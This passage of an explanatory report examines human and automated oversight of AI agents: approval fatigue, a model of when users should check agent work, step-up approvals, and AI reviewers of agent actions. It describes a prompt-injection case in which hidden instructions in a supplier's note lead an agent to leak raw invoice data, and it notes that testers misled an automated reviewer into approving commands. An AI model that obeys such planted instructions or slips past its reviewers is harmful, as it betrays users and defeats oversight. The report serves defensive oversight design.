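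The table applies the same proportional decline to all three starting rates, although nobody has shown that the two higher rates would fall this way.

| Catch rate at the start | One harmful among 10 | Among 50 | Among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 16% | 11% | 8% |
| 45% | 42% | 29% | 21% |
| 76% | 71% | 49% | 36% |

On these assumptions, someone who starts at 76% and answers 100 requests does better than someone who starts at 17% and answers ten. But at 33 seconds each, 100 requests take 55 minutes, and few people would keep up that pace. The 45% and 76% are surely too high for ordinary work, because half the actions reviewed were harmful, and people miss a larger share of harmful actions when they are rare.

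#### Choosing which requests to keep

The comparison between 100 requests and ten holds only if the harmful one is still among the ten. If the company picked ten at random and let the other 90 payments through, the clerk would stop the harmful one only 1.6% of the time, compared with 8% if she reviewed all 100. To do better than asking her about every payment, the company has to include the harmful one in the ten more than half the time.

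Trivial requests also use up attention that later ones need. In the worked example, each of the first fifty requests lowers the catch rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. Suppose a payment of 48,000 euros has a one in 1,000 chance of being fraudulent. One extra trivial request beforehand costs the company about 12 cents on average, because the clerk is slightly less likely to catch the fraud. Her time on that request, about eight seconds at 20 euros an hour, costs only about 4 cents. The 12-cent figure assumes that trivial requests wear down attention as much as serious ones do.

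#### Working back from a target

An organisation could instead decide what share of risky requests it needs the overseer to refuse, then work out how many requests that catch rate allows. The students in the app-store experiment refused 87% of risky apps at the start, and each warning with a fixed design cut the odds of refusal by about 2.7%. At that pace, the catch rate falls to 85% after about 6 warnings, 80% after 19 and 70% after 38. If the design changes, the catch rate falls to 80% after about 43 warnings.

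These numbers are running totals, not daily allowances. The students saw about five warnings a day, so they reached 19 in four days. Their decisions kept getting worse over three weeks, even though attention partly recovers overnight. If step-up requests work the same way, a daily limit slows the decline but doesn't stop it. An organisation with a target of 85% can make about a third as many requests as one with a target of 80%.

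### A model of when to check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated which checks save the most time. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Most disliked seeing the work only at the end, but one said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself."

The model works like this:

1. An agent carries out a plan with a fixed number of steps, each with a known chance of going right. Once a step goes wrong, everything after it counts as wrong too.
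2. At a check, the user confirms whether the work so far is right. If it is, she never has to look at those steps again.
3. If it is wrong, she goes back to the last confirmed step and inspects the following steps one by one until she finds the first error.
4. She tells the agent how to correct the error and waits while it redoes the work from there.
5. An algorithm starts at the end of the plan and works backwards. For each point, it finds the next check that gives the lowest expected time to finish the task.

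If the user has confirmed step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *confirm* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*diagnose* + *correct* + *redo* + *V*(*m* − 1)].

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and *V*(*i*) is the lowest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all choices of *j*.

One of the tasks in the main study was a 12-step image edit in which each step took the agent about 10 seconds. If the agent makes a mistake in step 2 and the only check is at the end, it has to redo eleven steps. With a check after step 4, it redoes only three, which saves 80 seconds of waiting. If the mistake comes in step 11, the check after step 4 takes up the user's time without saving any.

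#### What the study found

In the main study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with a single check at the end and once with the checks the model recommended. The recommended checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 people (81%) preferred them. These checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

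The saving may be smaller in ordinary use. It appears to cover only tasks that contained an error, and the extra checks only add time when there is no error. The agent's own work took about 78% of the total time, so a large part of the benefit was shorter waiting. Someone who does other things while the agent works would gain less.

The bigger limitation for security is that the model minimises only time. When each step is 99% reliable, its schedule for a 16-step task has one check, at the end, which is too late if the agent deleted the wrong folder in step 3. More reliable agents therefore get fewer checks, however much damage their remaining mistakes could do. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for other factors, such as money and risk, and require checks before high-stakes actions.

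#### If people miss errors

The model also assumes that every check reveals the truth. In the small first study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, even though they were looking for mistakes.

Suppose the user checks the image edit after six steps, each with a 91% chance of being right. Before she checks, the chance that all six are right is 57%. If she never misses an error, her approval raises that to 100%. If she catches 87% of errors, it rises to 91%, and if she catches 16%, only to 61%. In the last case, her approval is little evidence that the work is right, but the model would still treat all six steps as settled. If one of those steps was wrong and she noticed the error later, she would start looking for its source in the wrong place.

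If the overseer's catch rate also fell with every request, each check would make later ones less useful. The algorithm would then have to count the requests she had already answered, and it would probably reserve new ones for steps that nobody can undo. When to check reversible work is less clear, because a mistake she misses at one check may still be visible at the next.

### Fingerprints, key touches and typed numbers

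An organisation could replace the click on a permission prompt with a fingerprint, a touch on a security key or a typed number. One good reason to do so is to stop malware on the agent's computer from forging approvals, which Ganesan's design does by having the overseer sign them with her passkey. It is less clear that proving her identity would make her read the request.

A step-up request might get more careful attention because it is rare and takes effort. If a clerk clicks through routine prompts all day and gives a fingerprint only before a large payment, the different action may alert her that this request matters. Messages that look unlike routine notifications do hold people's attention better, at least for a few minutes, and effort can help too. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues found that with two pop-up designs, people responded to a change in the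 text as often after many repetitions as after a few. Both designs made people interact with the text, either by moving the pointer across it or by typing it out.

The argument against requiring a gesture is that people learn it and then do it without thinking. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with the plain design and the pointer swipe. With the plain design, 28% of people responded correctly to the change after one pop-up and 15% did after twenty. With the swipe, the share fell from 55% to 37%, whereas in the original experiment it had barely fallen, from 58% to 55%. Swiping was less resistant to repetition than the original experiment suggested, but it still more than doubled the share of correct responses after twenty pop-ups.

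A second study by the same team, with 1,236 people, had better results for the swipe. Participants had to accept messages from one sender and refuse those from an unknown one. Practising on twenty pop-ups instead of one raised the share of wrong choices by 16 percentage points with the plain design, but by only about 1 point with the swipe. The evidence on whether the effort wears off is therefore mixed, and nobody in these studies practised for more than a few minutes.

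In all of these experiments, participants swiped across the text that mattered. But a fingerprint is the same for every payment, and the clerk can give it without looking at the payee. She may also unlock her phone with it many times a day, so the gesture can be automatic even if step-up requests are rare. Touching a security key can be automatic too, unless she uses the key only for these requests. A fingerprint or a key touch therefore seems unlikely to restore much attention by itself.

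Making the person type a number could do more, depending on which number it is. Busse and colleagues reported that the design that made people type out the text kept its effect over repetitions, but people did not get faster at it and found it annoying. That might be acceptable for a few large payments a day, but hardly for a hundred routine commands.

A better version would have the clerk type the last four digits of the supplier's account from the invoice, without showing her the digits the agent has. If the agent had the wrong account, the digits would almost certainly not match, even if she typed them without thinking. The emailed links that Karlof and colleagues tested also made the habitual response the safe one. The method would still fail if the invoice were forged.

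A direct test would randomly assign overseers to approve requests by clicking, scanning a fingerprint or typing in details, then compare how often each group catches a bad request after fifty requests. The test would need about 430 people in each group to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 5% from one of 10%.

### Ways to make fewer requests

Each of the main ways to reduce requests leaves a different gap.

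| Method | What the overseer still sees | How harm can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Step-up only for irreversible actions | Payments, deletions, publications | Harmless-looking earlier steps make the final action harmful |
| Approving a whole plan | One plan before work starts | The agent departs from the plan |
| Grouping related actions | One summary of several actions | A bad item sits among good ones |
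| Automated screening | Actions the screener refers to her | The screener passes a harmful action and nobody sees it |

#### Irreversible actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules block some actions and approve others, and a person decides the rest. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. The clerk's agent could then draft payments freely but would need her approval to send one.

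The categories have to be fairly precise, because deleting a file that has a backup is very different from deleting the only copy. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable.

A check on the last step can still fail if the overseer cannot see what led up to it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice data into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, so the request looks fine.

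In one experiment, people approved 55% of harmful actions with the conventional prompt. That fell to 43% when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also showed the original instructions and a full log. Reorganising the same facts around the action's consequences lowered the rate to 24%, but this last improvement could be due to chance. Reorganising also did not help when the harm depended on several linked steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such actions with either version. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding the relevant facts, which roughly doubled the time people spent on each request.

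#### Plans and groups

Claude Code users reject whole plans much more often than single commands, which may mean they give plans more attention. But approving a plan does not protect the user if a hidden instruction later changes what the agent does. The system has to hold the agent to the plan and ask again when the agent departs from it.

Approval of a plan should also end when the task does. Permissions in Ganesan's design expire, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that standing permissions in existing products tend to widen, with no systematic way to narrow them again.

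Grouping works best when the items in a group are alike. The clerk could approve 18 payments to regular suppliers at their usual amounts as one group, and two payments to new accounts separately. If all 20 were in one list, the two that deserved a closer look would be easy to miss.

#### Automated screening

Screening removes by far the most requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a second AI agent to review the actions of its coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

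Under the worked example's assumptions, someone who had to answer all 720 requests would catch about 5% of the harmful ones. The automated reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions in one set of artificial tests, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands, so it is not a guarantee. When it wrongly approves an action, the user has no chance to catch the mistake.

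How the screener handles the actions it flags matters just as much. If it flags 90% of harmful actions and blocks them itself, all of that 90% are stopped, but if it refers them to a person who refuses 17% of them, only about 15% of harmful actions are stopped. In Yan's experiment, people approved nearly half of the excessive actions that the automated review referred to them. A screener should therefore block clearly harmful actions and refer only the uncertain ones. Hossain and colleagues propose a similar design in which the prompt states which evidence is missing.

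The two companies also handle repeated refusals differently. OpenAI stops the run, while Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The user then starts getting prompts just when the agent has been attempting things it should not. It helps that she has seen few prompts before then, but stopping the run is safer if she is likely to approve them without reading.

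### Measuring an organisation's own limit

Published catch rates come from other people doing other work, so an organisation would do better to measure its own. The most direct way is to send the overseer harmless test requests at random times of day and record whether they refuse. As in Anthropic's experiment, the organisation could change only the text of a genuine prompt, for example to show a payment to a made-up account.

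To find the limit, the company would also have to vary the number of requests, for example by randomly assigning teams to 10 or 50 a day. If the true catch rates were 16% and 8%, it would need about 255 tests in each group to detect the difference reliably. With 20 overseers per group each tested once a week, that would take about three months, and probably longer because repeated tests of the same person tend to give similar results.

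Test requests can make people look more careful than they are. If one real request in 10,000 is harmful and the company makes one in 100 a test, suspicious requests become about a hundred times more common. Overseers may also learn to recognise the tests, especially if the tests are cruder than real attacks. Telling people that they missed a test also changes their behaviour. In Busse and colleagues' second study, people who lost more of their bonus at their first mistake were slightly more careful afterwards. This is good for security, but the next test then measures how careful people are just after a warning.

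Refusal rates would be easy to collect under Ganesan's design, which would keep a signed record of every step-up request a person approved or denied. But as the Claude Code figures showed, a high approval rate doesn't prove that the person is careless. Nor does a high refusal rate prove care, since someone who refused 16% of requests at random would also catch 16% of the tests. The company should therefore compare refusals of test requests with refusals of legitimate ones. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the more informative prompt raised refusals of harmful actions from 45% to 76%, but also raised refusals of harmless ones from 8% to 14%.

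Response times are even easier to misread, as they are in login records. In Busse and colleagues' replication, the median time with the swipe design fell 85%, from 32 seconds at the first pop-up to about 5 at the twentieth, while the share of people who responded correctly fell by only a third. Slow answers can mislead too. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took 39 seconds with the full log and 33 with the consequence summary, but did no better with the log.

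Very short approval times are still informative, because an overseer who approves a 30-word request in one second cannot have read it all.
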